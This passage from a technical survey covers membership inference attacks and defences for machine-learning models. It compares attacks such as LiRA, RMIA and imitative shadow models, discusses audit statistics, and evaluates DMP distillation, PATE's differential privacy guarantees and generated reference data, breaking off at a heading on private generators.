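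Du and colleagues compared ten of these imitations with LiRA's 256 shadow models and ran RMIA with its recommended settings. The table gives the TPR at an FPR of 0.1%.

| Dataset | LiRA, online | RMIA, online | Imitative, online | LiRA, offline | RMIA, offline | Imitative, offline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | 2.6% | 0.6% | 3.6% | 0.9% | 0.8% | 3.4% |
| CIFAR100 | 18.0% | 5.1% | 19.8% | 2.7% | 3.6% | 7.3% |
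| Purchase100 | 11.3% | 4.7% | 16.6% | 0.06% | 0.14% | 9.5% |
| Texas100 | 24.2% | 10.6% | 24.9% | 0.17% | 0.46% | 10.6% |

An offline test can greatly understate the risk to members. On Texas100, offline LiRA identified 0.17% of members, hardly more than guessing would, while online LiRA identified 24%. A hospital that ran only the offline attack could have released the model believing it was safe.

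The imitation accounts for much of the improvement. On CIFAR10, the offline attack's true positive rate fell from 3.4% to 2.5% when Du and colleagues trained the imitations by ordinary distillation, and to 1.5% when they used independent shadow models instead.

Published comparisons of RMIA and LiRA conflict. Zarifzadeh and colleagues report that RMIA matches or beats online LiRA at low false-positive rates, except in some results on CIFAR100, while Du and colleagues report that it does far worse. Jebreel and colleagues, citing other comparisons, say that RMIA does not outperform LiRA once the attacker has more than 128 shadow models. Each new attack performs best in the paper that introduces it, so an auditor should run several and report the highest result. LiRA should be one of them, because *Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors* (2026) describes it as the main benchmark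 for new attacks, and *Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density* (2026) says that the strongest attacks still require many shadow models.

### When the average hides one person

TPR at a low FPR is still an average over all members, so it can hide a complete loss of privacy for one person. *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) illustrates this with a deliberately absurd defence called "name and shame". It outputs 1 if one particular person's record is in the training data and 0 if it is not, and reveals nothing about anyone else. In a test on 50,000 records, the TPR can exceed the FPR by at most 0.002 percentage points, even though that person has no privacy. Adding more records lowers this maximum, which makes the defence look even better.

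Real models also expose some people more than others. The risk to one record is the share of models trained on it that the attack would correctly flag, at a fixed false positive rate on models trained without it. *On Reliability of Membership Inference Vulnerability Evaluation* (Jälkö, Pradhan and colleagues, 2026) cites a result by Aerni and colleagues in which this share reached 99.9% for a single record at a false positive rate of 0.1%, while the average over all records was 4%.

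Measuring a record's risk directly at a low false positive rate (FPR) takes many models. With 128 OUT models for a record, a single false alarm gives an FPR of 0.8%, so the auditor cannot measure an FPR of 0.1% by counting false alarms and must rely on the tail of the fitted normal curve. The accuracy of the result then depends on whether the values are normally distributed.

Jälkö and colleagues identify two further errors in the usual procedure. The more common one is to apply a single threshold to all records' likelihood ratios. The average FPR may be 0.1%, but the rate will be much higher for some records than for others. This can change which of two defences looks more private. The offline score avoids the problem because it measures where the target's confidence falls in the record's own OUT distribution. A threshold of 0.1% then gives every record the same FPR, provided the normal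 curves fit.

The other error exaggerates the risk. Auditors usually draw every shadow model's training set from one fixed pool, often taking half each time. These sets overlap, so the models vary less than models trained on fresh data would. If all of the variation came from the choice of data, sampling half of the pool would halve the variance, and a record with a true AUC of 84% would get an estimate of about 92%. Dividing the variance by one minus the sampled fraction corrects this, but it overcorrects if some of the variation comes from the randomness of training, which does not depend on the pool.

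### Running an audit

The ratio of a model's average test loss to its average training loss can be calculated with little compute before training any shadow models. Jebreel and colleagues found that this ratio closely tracks LiRA's success. One of their CIFAR10 classifiers had a generalisation gap of only six points, but its test loss was 71 times its training loss, and LiRA's TPR was 10.3% at an FPR of 0.1%. Stronger measures against overfitting reduced the ratio to 1.9 and the TPR to 2.7%. A high ratio is a reason to retrain before running an audit, but a Purchase100 model with a ratio of 1.7 still had a TPR of 4.5%, so a low ratio does not show that a model is safe. Carlini and colleagues found that the generalisation gap is an even poorer guide, since some models with identical gaps differed a hundredfold in TPR.

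The audit itself could then go as follows:

1. **Choose the records.** Before training, the auditor draws a random pool of records and flips a coin for each to decide whether it goes into the training set. Members and non-members then come from the same population. If patients have several hospital stays, the coin decides for the whole patient. The auditor should also report rare cases separately, and may add canaries, records chosen because they should be among the easiest to detect.
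2. **Train the shadow models.** For online LiRA, 256 is the usual number and 64 a reasonable minimum, with each record in half of the training sets. Every shadow model must go through the complete training procedure, including the defence; for a distilled model, that means both teacher and student.
3. **Set the threshold without the target model's answers.** The auditor finds the threshold that gives the desired FPR on the shadow models, then applies it to the target and counts true and false positives.
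4. **Repeat the audit with retrained models.** The overall TPR may be similar from run to run while the list of flagged people changes. Jebreel and colleagues found that rankings of records by likelihood ratio were more stable than these lists, though a very short list of the most exposed records still varied.

Choosing the threshold from the target's own answers gives an upper bound on what an outside attacker could do with the same scores. For example, Jebreel and colleagues used shadow models of a well-regularised CIFAR10 classifier to set thresholds for an FPR of 0.001%. When they applied these thresholds to other models, the actual FPR averaged 0.033%. If 1% of the tested records were members, the attack's precision would average 67%, compared with the 100% they obtained with thresholds fitted to the target.

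The coin flips in step 1 remove records from training, which may leave a small hospital with too little data. The hospital can instead audit copies of the model trained on random halves of the data, then train the released model on all the records. This audit measures the training procedure on smaller datasets, so the released model may leak more or less than the copies.

### How many non-members an audit needs

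An FPR of 0.1% on 1,000 non-members means one false alarm. The threshold then depends on the one or two non-members with the highest scores, so replacing one unusual patient could change the reported TPR considerably. The uncertainty in the FPR is also large. The table applies the exact binomial (Clopper–Pearson) formula to three invented audits, each with a measured FPR of 0.1% at a threshold fixed beforehand.

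| Non-members | False alarms | 95% confidence interval for the FPR |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.003% to 0.56% |
| 10,000 | 10 | 0.05% to 0.18% |
| 100,000 | 100 | 0.08% to 0.12% |

If the smallest audit also tested 1,000 members and identified 50, the TPR is 5%, with a fairly precise interval from 3.7% to 6.5%. But the attack might be flagging members 50 times as often as non-members, or only nine times as often if the true FPR is 0.56%. Even finding no false alarms would leave the FPR uncertain, because the interval for 0 out of 1,000 reaches 0.37%.

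Published results at an FPR of 0.001% need particular care. On a test with 25,000 non-members, that rate corresponds to 0.25 false alarms, so the reported figure is the TPR with no false alarms.

Auditors can obtain more scores from the same records by attacking many retrained models. Jebreel and colleagues used each of their 256 models as the target in turn. But a record that is easy to mistake for a member may cause false alarms on many of these models, so the scores are not independent and the binomial interval would be too narrow. It is better to recompute the result on many random resamples of whole records, keeping each record's scores together, and report the range.

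A hospital with only 1,000 spare records and one model to test should report the TPR at an FPR of 1% as its main result. That FPR corresponds to ten false alarms, which give it an interval of 0.5% to 1.8%, wide but usable. The hospital can also show the curve below 1%, with the number of false alarms marked beside each point.

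## Distillation with a separate reference dataset

Ordinary training directly lowers the model's loss on each private record, and membership inference attacks exploit that lower loss. Distillation for Membership Privacy (DMP) removes this direct step by training the released model only on a teacher's predictions for other people's records. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2019) proposed the method in *Reconciling Utility and Membership Privacy via Knowledge Distillation*. The published version, *Membership Privacy for Machine Learning Models Through Knowledge Transfer* (Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, 2021), adds a new criterion for choosing those other records.

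### How DMP works

1. The defender trains a teacher on the private records in the ordinary way. The teacher overfits and is as exposed as any undefended model.
2. The defender chooses a reference dataset. Its records need no labels, but they must not overlap with the private records and should come from a similar distribution.
3. The teacher computes a confidence vector for each reference record, sometimes at a raised temperature. These vectors are the soft labels.
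4. The defender trains a student with the same architecture as the teacher to reproduce the soft labels.
5. The defender releases the student and keeps the teacher secret.

The loss in step 4 is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. If the student gives class *i* a probability of *s*ᵢ and the teacher gives it *t*ᵢ, the loss on that record is

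Σᵢ *s*ᵢ log(*s*ᵢ / *t*ᵢ)

The loss is zero only when the student's probabilities match the teacher's. Suppose the teacher gives three classes probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. A student that gives them 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 has a loss of 0.03, while an overconfident student that gives them 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 has a loss of 0.28. If the students were trained on an ordinary label for the first class instead, the overconfident student would have the lower loss.

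A private record can now affect the student only by changing the teacher's predictions on reference records, but some information still gets through. In the 2019 experiments on Purchase100, the student correctly classified 86.9% of the private records and 74.3% of test records, although it had trained on neither. The teacher's soft labels for other shoppers conveyed something about the shoppers it had trained on, much as Hinton and colleagues' student learned about 3s from soft labels on other digits.

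Papers differ on what records the reference dataset may contain. In 2019, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr called the records non-sensitive, but a later version of their paper allows sensitive ones and tests the risk to them. Chourasia and colleagues call the reference dataset "public". A hospital with no public data might still have unlabelled records, or might hold back some of its labelled ones. DMP can use either, provided the hospital also considers the privacy of the people in them.

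### Which reference records leak least

The 2021 criterion is to prefer reference records on which the teacher's prediction has low entropy, with most of the probability on one class. The argument for it involves two teachers, one trained on all the private records and the other on all but one patient's. If a student is about equally likely to end up with any given parameters under either teacher, even an attacker who has those parameters learns little about whether the teacher was trained on that patient's record.

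LiRA reduces the same comparison to a single confidence value. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr instead assume a formula for the probability of a full set of parameters. They treat training as a random draw from a posterior distribution over parameters, in which parameters become exponentially less likely as their total loss on the training data rises. Leaving aside constants, the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities is then

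Σ over reference records (loss against the second teacher's label − loss against the first teacher's label)

A reference record contributes little to this sum if its soft label hardly depends on the patient. The sum can grow as the defender adds reference records, since each one can pass some of the patient's influence to the student.

To find the records whose labels depend least on any one patient, the argument uses a linear approximation of influence. In its standard form, removing record *z* from *n* training records changes the loss on a reference record *x* by about

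(1/*n*) × (gradient at *x*)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ (gradient at *z*)

where *H* is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. The gradient at *x* is small if the teacher already fits *x* confidently. According to the approximation, then, removing one patient should barely change a confident prediction. A check on Purchase100 agreed with this: the student was harder to attack when the teacher's predictions on its reference records had lower entropy.

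Neither assumption holds exactly for a real network. Stochastic gradient descent does not draw parameters from this posterior, and the linear approximation describes only small changes around the trained teacher, whereas memorising an unusual record can be a large change. Suppose a patient's first hospital stay is in the private data and a nearly identical second stay is in the reference dataset. The teacher's prediction for the second stay may be confident only because the teacher memorised the first. The gradient at the second stay is then tiny, so the approximation predicts that the first stay has almost no influence on this prediction, yet a teacher trained without the first stay might give a very uncertain one. The entropy criterion would select the second stay. A hospital should therefore put all of a patient's stays on the same side of the split and check for near-duplicates before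 it applies the criterion.

In the 2019 version, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr recommended the opposite. They argued that the defender should choose reference records with high-entropy predictions, because low entropy is typical of records that resemble the training data. They tested this by distilling an AlexNet classifier on CIFAR100 with three sets of images: the reference records, the teacher's training records, and an equal mixture of the two. As the share of training records rose, the entropy of the soft labels fell and the student's predictions differed more between members and non-members.

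That experiment changed entropy and membership together, so it is good evidence against distilling on the teacher's own training records but does not show which non-members to choose. The confusion continued after the 2019 version. Chourasia and colleagues write in one place that DMP removes low-entropy records and in another that it removes high-entropy ones. Someone implementing DMP should start from the 2021 rule but compare it with random selection in an audit, since the nearly identical hospital stays show how that rule can fail.

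### Temperature, selection and size

A defender who finds that the student leaks too much can raise the temperature, select reference records more strictly or use fewer of them. According to Chourasia and colleagues, each of these changes also lowers the student's accuracy.

Raising the temperature brings all soft labels closer to equal probabilities, so the labels from a teacher trained with a patient's data and one trained without it also move closer together. At an infinite temperature every label would be the same, so the labels would reveal nothing about the patient, but the student would learn nothing from them either. The defender can still choose low-entropy records, on which the teacher is most confident, and then soften their labels.

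In 2019, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr varied the temperature for AlexNet on CIFAR100:

| Model | Accuracy on private records | Test accuracy | Attack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 100% | 36.8% | 91.3% |
| DMP, temperature 2 | 46.6% | 37.3% | 57.4% |
| DMP, temperature 4 | 42.2% | 35.7% | 55.6% |
| DMP, temperature 6 | 36.4% | 32.8% | 52.5% |
| DMP, temperature 8 | 12.1% | 12.3% | 51.7% |

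Most of the protection came from distillation itself. At a temperature of 2, attack accuracy fell by 34 points with no loss of test accuracy. Raising the temperature from 6 to 8 lowered attack accuracy by less than one more point and ruined the classifier. The best temperature also depends on the model. With DenseNet-12, a more accurate image classifier, test accuracy was 61.6% at a temperature of 2, 63.1% at 4 and 54.9% at 6. The main results use a temperature of 4 for these two models on CIFAR100 and 1, meaning no extra softening, for the other models.

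Strict selection by entropy leaves the student with records that are easy to classify. These records provide less information about where the teacher's decision boundary lies, which may explain the loss of accuracy. The size of the reference dataset involves a similar trade-off between accuracy and privacy. On Purchase100, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr found that larger reference datasets raised both test accuracy and attack accuracy. Both gains slowed once the student matched the teacher's test accuracy.

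### The published results

The table gives test accuracy and the accuracy of a white-box attack. The Texas100 row comes from the 2021 version and the other rows from the 2019 version. DenseNet-19 has about 26 million parameters, while DenseNet-12 has fewer than one million.

| Dataset and model | Undefended: test | Undefended: attack | DMP: test | DMP: attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase100, fully connected | 74.9% | 82.3% | 74.3% | 55.5% |
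| Texas100, fully connected | 48.7% | 84.0% | 48.6% | 55.3% |
| CIFAR100, AlexNet | 36.8% | 90.3% | 35.7% | 55.7% |
| CIFAR100, DenseNet-12 | 65.2% | 72.2% | 63.1% | 53.7% |
| CIFAR100, DenseNet-19 | 65.5% | 82.3% | 65.3% | 54.7% |
| CIFAR10, AlexNet | 67.5% | 77.9% | 65.0% | 51.3% |

DMP reduced test accuracy by at most 2.5 points and brought the accuracy of every attack below 56%. Without a defence, attacks were ten points more accurate on the larger DenseNet than on the smaller one, but DMP narrowed this gap to only one point.

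Training on other people's records appears to matter more than the softness of the labels. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr also trained Texas100 models on the private records with label smoothing and a penalty on large parameters, but the white-box attack still reached 86.0%. DMP also changed the gradients that white-box attacks rely on. The undefended models had much smaller gradients on members than on non-members, while the students' gradients had almost the same distribution on both groups.

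These results predate LiRA, and attack accuracy can be low even when an attack fully exposes a few people. An attack would reach the 53.7% accuracy for DenseNet-12 if it identified 1,850 of the 25,000 private images with certainty and labelled every other image a non-member. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr suggest that a higher temperature would protect outliers but somewhat reduce the model's accuracy. An average over all members cannot confirm that outliers are protected.

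The attack in the table, a neural network of the type that Nasr and colleagues designed, was not always the strongest available either. The Purchase100 student was 12.6 points more accurate on private records than on test records, so the gap attack would have reached 56.3%, slightly more than the white-box attack's 55.5%. The figures in the table are best read as lower bounds on what an attacker could have achieved in 2019. The section "How distilled models still leak membership" covers later attacks on students.

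The small loss of accuracy also depends on having enough extra records. For CIFAR100, the teacher trained on 25,000 images and the student on another 25,000 without labels, while for Purchase100 each had 10,000 records. The undefended model never used the student's records. A hospital that has to take its reference dataset from its own labelled records should compare the student with a model trained on all of them, which would probably be more accurate than the undefended models in the table.

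When the DenseNet-12 student trained on both the true and soft labels of the reference records, its test accuracy rose to 67.2%, two points above the undefended model, and attack accuracy fell to 51.8%. On Purchase100, test accuracy rose to 77.2% and attack accuracy fell to 51.4%. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr conclude that DMP can improve accuracy as well as privacy. But the student had twice as many labelled records as the undefended model, which could by itself explain the higher accuracy.

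In all these experiments, the reference records came from the same benchmark as the private ones. A hospital that uses another country's public records, with different patients and coding habits, may lose more accuracy than the table shows.

### The risk to people in the reference dataset

The student trains directly on the reference records, so they are its members in the ordinary sense. If they are private, DMP may move part of the risk from one group of patients to another. In the later version of their paper, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr attacked the students to identify reference records:

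| Dataset and model | Test accuracy | Accuracy on reference records | White-box attack | Black-box attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase100, fully connected | 74.1% | 80.8% | 53.1% | 52.6% |
| Texas100, fully connected | 48.6% | 52.0% | 52.2% | 52.0% |
| CIFAR100, AlexNet | 35.7% | 35.9% | 50.9% | 50.5% |
| CIFAR100, DenseNet-12 | 63.1% | 65.1% | 53.0% | 52.2% |
| CIFAR10, AlexNet | 65.0% | 66.7% | 53.9% | 52.7% |

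The DMP paper concludes that DMP poses no membership risk to the reference records, reasoning that the student learns noisy soft labels for them, so each record has little unique influence on it. This conclusion is too strong, although the attacks do come close to random guessing. On CIFAR10, the white-box attack was more accurate on reference records (53.9%) than on the private records that DMP is meant to protect (51.3%). With DenseNet-12, the two groups were about equally exposed, at 53.0% and 53.7%.

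The Purchase100 and Texas100 figures are harder to interpret. The students were several points more accurate on the reference records than on test records. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr attribute this gap to their choice of easy reference records. An attacker could then score above 50% by recognising easy records, without detecting any effect of training. A fairer test would apply the same selection to a larger pool and randomly leave half of the selected records out of training. Those records would be equally easy, so they could serve as non-members.

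A hospital with sensitive reference records should audit both groups and report the results separately. The favourable figures above come from training the student on soft labels. If the hospital adds the true labels to gain accuracy, the student learns the reference records much as an ordinary classifier would, so the hospital needs to test those records again.

### PATE: a noisy vote among separate teachers

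DMP comes with measurements but no guarantee. Private Aggregation of Teacher Ensembles (PATE), an earlier method, also trains a student on separate unlabelled data, but limits mathematically what any one private record can contribute to its labels. Papernot, Abadi and colleagues (2016), in *Semi-supervised Knowledge Transfer for Deep Learning from Private Training Data*, designed it as follows:

1. The defender divides the private records into many parts that do not overlap and trains one teacher on each.
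2. For each reference record to be labelled, every teacher votes for one class.
3. The defender adds random noise to each class's vote count and gives the student only the class with the highest noisy count.
4. The defender trains the student on the reference records, releases it and keeps the teachers secret.

Because each person's record is in only one part, it can change at most one vote. Papernot and colleagues used Laplace noise with a scale of 20 in their main experiments. With that noise, 250 teachers and two classes, one can use their formula to calculate how often the leading class wins and how much that changes if one teacher changes its vote.

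| Votes | Leading class wins | After one teacher switches |
|---|---|---|
| 200 to 50 | 99.87% | 99.86% |
| 130 to 120 | 62.1% | 59.8% |

When the teachers agree, one record has almost no effect on the label, and the privacy loss is very small. The record has more effect when the vote is close, and the label is also more likely to be wrong.

If the defender answered users' queries directly with noisy votes, every answer would reveal a little more about the private records. A student needs only a fixed number of labels, and further queries to it add no privacy loss. *On the Protection of Private Information in Machine Learning Systems* (2017) also argues for using a student because publishing the teachers would expose models derived directly from the private data. It therefore recommends training the student on examples disjoint from that data.

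PATE limits the number of labels by using semi-supervised learning, in which the student also learns from unlabelled reference records. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, the student had 9,000 images but only 100 labels from the teachers. Papernot and colleagues also tried giving the student the teachers' combined probabilities, as in ordinary distillation. With 50 teachers on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, this improved accuracy a little, but they judged the gain too small to justify revealing the whole vector of probabilities.

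*Scalable Private Learning with PATE* (Papernot, Song and colleagues, 2018) made the vote more selective. Before releasing a label, the defender adds noise to the leading class's vote count and checks it against a threshold, typically 60% to 80% of the number of teachers. If the noisy count is below the threshold, the student gets no label for that record. Another variant also skips records on which the student already agrees with the teachers. Both methods reserve the privacy budget for the labels most useful to the student.

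The 2018 version also replaced Laplace noise with Gaussian noise, which produces extreme values less often. Papernot and colleagues estimate that when the leading class is ahead by four times the noise scale, the wrong class wins roughly 2% of the time with Laplace noise and one time in ten million with Gaussian noise.

### What PATE guarantees

PATE satisfies differential privacy. Let *D* and *D′* be two private datasets that differ in one record. For any set *S* of possible outcomes of training, the guarantee is

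probability of *S* with *D* ≤ *e*^ε × probability of *S* with *D′* + δ

Here ε (epsilon) limits how much the record can change the probabilities, and δ (delta) is a small allowance for failure. If *S* contains all the students that would lead an attacker to call the record a member, the formula becomes a limit on the attack:

true-positive rate ≤ *e*^ε × false-positive rate + δ

The last column of the table applies this limit at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Adult contains census records, Diabetes contains hospital records, and Glyph contains images of 150 printed symbols.

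| Dataset | PATE version | Student accuracy | Accuracy without privacy | ε | Highest possible true-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2016 | 98.0% | 99.2% | 2.04 | 0.8% |
| MNIST | 2018 | 98.5% | 99.2% | 1.97 | 0.7% |
| SVHN | 2016 | 90.7% | 92.8% | 8.19 | no limit |
| SVHN | 2018 | 91.6% | 92.8% | 4.96 | 14% |
| Adult | 2018 | 83.7% | 85.0% | 1.90 | 0.7% |
| Diabetes | 2016 | 93.9% | 93.8% | 1.44 | 0.4% |
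| Glyph | 2018 | 73.2% | 82.2% | 0.84 | 0.2% |

At an ε of 8.19, the formula's upper bound on the true-positive rate is above 100%, so it guarantees no protection at this false-positive rate. An attack might still fail against that student, but the defender would have to show this by testing. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr point out that PATE's evaluation did not measure how well attacks worked against its students.

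When ε is small, the differential privacy guarantee is much stronger than any audit. It covers the most unusual patient as well as the average one, and it holds against attacks not yet invented. It also holds when the attacker has the student's parameters and can query the model without limit.

Papernot and colleagues' analysis makes no assumption about how a teacher responds to its data, so it holds even if changing one record changes that teacher completely. A hospital can therefore put all of a patient's stays in the same part of the data. The patient then still controls only one vote, so the same ε protects all of their stays together.

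PATE's guarantee does not cover the student's own reference records, which Papernot and colleagues require to be public or non-sensitive. They consider this a mild condition because public medical datasets exist. If a hospital has no such data and uses patient records instead, PATE does not protect those patients.

The ε values in the table also need added noise before publication, because they are calculated from the teachers' actual votes and so can leak information about the private records. A general analysis, which ignores how strongly the teachers agreed, gives higher values of 5.8 for the first MNIST result and about 26 for the first SVHN result. In 2016, Papernot and colleagues did not add this noise to their reported figures, but estimated that its scale would be below 0.5 for MNIST and below 1.0 for SVHN. In 2018, Papernot and colleagues estimated that the correction would increase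 ε by less than 50% of the original estimate.

### The cost of splitting the data

PATE needs many teachers so that the noise rarely changes the winning label, but adding teachers leaves fewer records for each. On MNIST, 250 teachers with about 240 images each averaged 83.9% accuracy. Their noisy vote reached 93.2%, compared with 99.2% for one model trained on all the images. On SVHN, which has more images, the teachers averaged 83.2%, their noisy vote reached 87.8%, and a single model reached 92.8%. The students were more accurate than the votes they learned from because they also learned from unlabelled images. Papernot and colleagues warn that PATE may work less well on data such as medical records, whose categories are less distinct than digits.

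Their Diabetes experiment is encouraging because the student predicted readmission within 30 days as accurately as a model trained without privacy, even though each of the 250 teachers had only about 136 records. But the task has only two classes, and the teachers were random forests using 18 features, which need far less data than a neural network with thousands of inputs.

Texas100 would be much harder. If a hospital divided 10,000 records among 250 teachers, each teacher would have 40 records, which could cover at most 40 of the 100 procedures. With ten teachers, each would have 1,000 records, but noise with a scale of 20 would overwhelm their ten votes. Reducing the noise enough for those votes to decide the label would remove most of the privacy guarantee. The Glyph experiment, with 150 classes, avoided this problem because it had about 65 million images, or 13,000 for each of 5,000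 teachers. Even then, the student was nine points less accurate than a model trained without privacy.

Shejwalkar and Houmansadr object that an individual customer of a machine-learning service is unlikely to have that much data. DMP avoids the problem by training its one teacher on all the private records, which largely explains why it keeps more accuracy on small datasets. The drawback is that one patient can influence every soft label the student receives. Chourasia and colleagues also avoid small teachers, by letting the teachers' training sets overlap. If the hospital's 10,000 records are split into ten parts, each teacher trains on nine of them, which gives it 9,000 records rather than 1,000. But each patient then influences nine of the ten teachers, so PATE's argument that one person can change only one vote no longer applies.

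## Replacing the reference dataset with generated data

DMP and PATE both train the student on records from outside the private data. A defender without such records can try to make them by training a generator on the private records and using the teacher to label its output. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr tested this on CIFAR10 with a DCGAN, a generative adversarial network (GAN) that produces images.

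A GAN consists of two networks that train against each other. The discriminator learns to distinguish real images from generated ones, while the generator learns to turn random numbers into images that the discriminator classifies as real. After training, the defender can use the generator to produce as many images as are needed to train the student.

Shejwalkar and Houmansadr trained the DCGAN on the same 25,000 images as the AlexNet teacher. The last column of the table is computed from the generalisation gap.

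| Student's training data | Test accuracy | Generalisation gap | White-box attack | Gap attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12,500 generated images | 53.0% | 2.1 points | 50.3% | 51.1% |
| 25,000 generated images | 56.8% | 3.5 points | 51.3% | 51.8% |
| 37,500 generated images | 57.5% | 5.0 points | 52.1% | 52.5% |
| 25,000 real reference images | 65.0% | 3.1 points | 51.3% | 51.6% |
| Undefended model | 67.5% | 32.5 points | 77.9% | 66.3% |

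The white-box attack did equally well whether the student learned from 25,000 reference images or 25,000 generated ones, but the student that learned from generated images was 8.2 points less accurate. The gap attack beat the white-box attack on all four students, so the white-box figures slightly understate the risk.

Shejwalkar and Houmansadr conclude that DMP outperforms earlier defences even with generated data. The CIFAR10 results give some support for this. Adversarial regularisation, which trains a classifier to resist a simulated attacker, reached a test accuracy of 53.4% with a white-box attack accuracy of 51.9%. The student trained with 25,000 generated images had higher test accuracy and lower attack accuracy.

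Chourasia and colleagues later repeated the comparison with a Wide ResNet, a much more accurate classifier. Test accuracy was 75.5% with generated images and 82.2% with real ones, so the better classifier reduced the loss of accuracy, but only to 6.7 points. Generated data was also slightly worse for privacy. The white-box attack reached 52.6% with generated images and 51.4% with real ones, compared with 66.0% on the undefended model. The student trained on generated images was 5.6 points more accurate on the private images than on test images, while the difference for the other student was two points. One possible reason is that the generated images resemble the private ones they came from.

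Chourasia and colleagues obtained the 75.5% after tuning the loss, replacing the KL divergence with the mean squared difference between the student's and teacher's outputs because that worked better with generated images. They did not select reference images by entropy in either version, because DMP's published code does not.

### Where the accuracy goes

Chourasia and colleagues attribute the loss to lower data quality, which could mean several things. Real reference images give the student examples of cats and trucks that look different from those in the private data. A generator can only vary and recombine what it learned from the private images, which may be why increasing the number of generated images from 25,000 to 37,500 added only 0.7 points.

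GANs also tend to leave out rare kinds of image, because a generator can fool the discriminator with common ones. The student then gets no soft labels for the missing kinds. Other generated images may be malformed, such as an animal that is half cat and half dog. The teacher never trained on anything like this but must still divide its probability among the ten classes, so its soft label may be close to arbitrary.

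Neither experiment separates these causes. Chourasia and colleagues judged their generated images natural and diverse enough, yet the student still fell well short, so inspecting samples is a poor test of whether they will teach a student well. A more useful check is to count how often the teacher predicts each class on the generated data and compare this with the true frequencies. Their DCGAN was unconditional, so a defender who finds a class missing cannot direct it to generate more images of that class.

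The loss could be larger on hospital records. A DCGAN relies on neighbouring pixels being related, but the columns of a hospital record have no such order. A generator for Texas100 would have to learn from about 100 patients per procedure to produce 6,170 yes/no features that are medically consistent with one another. Chourasia and colleagues tested DMP with generated data on CIFAR10 alone, so their results don't show how well it would work on either tabular dataset.

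### Training a generator against the teacher

Data-free distillation uses a generator that never sees the private records. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr cite one version, by Micaelli and Storkey (2019), as a way to generate reference data. It works roughly as follows:

1. The defender trains the teacher on the private records and then freezes its parameters.
2. An untrained generator turns a batch of random numbers into artificial inputs.
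3. The teacher and the student each compute a confidence vector for every input.
4. The defender adjusts the generator to increase the KL divergence between the two vectors, following the gradient back through both networks.
5. The defender adjusts the student to reduce that divergence, usually several times for each change to the generator.
6. The defender repeats steps 2 to 5 many times, then releases the student and keeps or deletes the rest.

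The generator learns to produce inputs on which the student disagrees with the teacher, and the student learns to match the teacher on them. This training does not favour inputs with low-entropy predictions, which DMP's selection rule prefers, so a defender who wants them must add a term to the generator's loss. Other versions of data-free distillation reward inputs that the teacher classifies confidently and that are spread evenly across classes.

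Some versions also make the generated inputs match the averages and variances that the teacher's internal layers stored during training. This usually produces more realistic images, but these statistics summarize the private records, so the generator learns from those records indirectly.

### Why unfamiliar images can still leak

A student trained by data-free distillation can still learn about a particular patient, even though the generated inputs often look like coloured noise. The information about patients is in the teacher's soft labels, which can be revealing even when the inputs are meaningless.

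Suppose a teacher trained with one patient's record assigns a rare procedure a probability of 0.30 on a noise-like input, while a teacher trained without that record assigns it 0.05. A student that learns the 0.30 learns something that depends on that patient's record, even though the input resembles no real patient's record. Over many such inputs, these differences could change the student's confidence on the patient's own record.

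DMP's analysis supports the same conclusion. The sum that measures leakage compares the two teachers' soft labels on each reference record and has no term for what the record looks like. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr advise choosing reference records far from the private data in input space, but their derivation yields only the entropy rule, not this advice.

One of their own tests also suggests that distance is a poor guide. They tried an adaptive attack that classifies a record as a member if it lies close to a reference record, on the theory that the teacher makes low-entropy predictions on both. The attack did little better than guessing, and they found no correlation between how close two records were and the entropy of the teacher's predictions on them.

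Data-free distillation may even make membership leakage worse. A student that matched the teacher on every possible input would be exactly as exposed as the teacher. A fixed reference dataset limits the number of inputs on which the student can copy the teacher, but a generator that keeps supplying new inputs on which the two models disagree removes that limit. Real students never match their teachers perfectly, so a defender needs an audit to find out how much membership information the student retains.

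### What the generator remembers

Training a generator on private records creates a second way for them to leak. If the generator memorises a patient's record, it may output a near copy, which the teacher will probably label almost as confidently as the original. Training the student on that copy is much like distilling on the teacher's own training data, which DMP is designed to avoid.

Both DCGAN experiments tested attacks on the student but not on the generator. Their results include any leakage that reached the student through generated images, but average attack accuracy would hardly change if the generator had copied only a few private images. An auditor should also retrain the generator for every shadow model.

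Newer generators, such as diffusion models, can memorise a great deal of their training data. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images, and generates a new image by starting from noise and removing it in steps. *Dual-Model Defense* (2024) says these models are vulnerable to membership inference because they tend to replicate training data. The risk is highest for a fine-tuned model, meaning one trained further on a small dataset, and an organisation with few images would probably make its generator this way.

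Lian, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Noise as a Probe*, attacked fine-tuned diffusion models without seeing their parameters. Their attack exploits a flaw in how the models train. The noisiest training images should contain no trace of the original, but with the noise settings of Stable Diffusion, a widely used public model, about 7% of the original signal's amplitude remains. The model learns to use this trace. The attack has three steps:

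1. The attacker takes the image in question and runs the public model's generation process backwards, which gives starting noise that carries a trace of the image.
2. The attacker gives this noise and the image's caption to the fine-tuned model.
3. If the output is close enough to the original image, the attacker calls the image a member.

The attack reached an AUC of 90.5% and identified 21.8% of members at a false-positive rate of 1%. In a preliminary test on Pokémon pictures, Lian and colleagues measured the distance between original images and the model's outputs for the same captions. The average distance was 0.38 for members and 0.40 for non-members when the outputs started from ordinary random noise, and 0.28 and 0.51 when they started from noise computed from each image, here with the fine-tuned model itself. A defender who looked only at samples generated from random noise could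 easily have missed the memorisation.

This attack requires access to the generator, including control of its starting noise. A hospital that deletes the generator and releases only the student is not open to it, although memorised images could still reach the student during distillation. *Synthetic and (Un)Secure* reports that attacks on generators work very well when the attacker's evaluation data closely match the training data, and much less well otherwise. The hospital's auditor has closely matching data and should use it, because a failed attack with unsuitable data is weak evidence that the risk is low.

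### A generator with differential privacy

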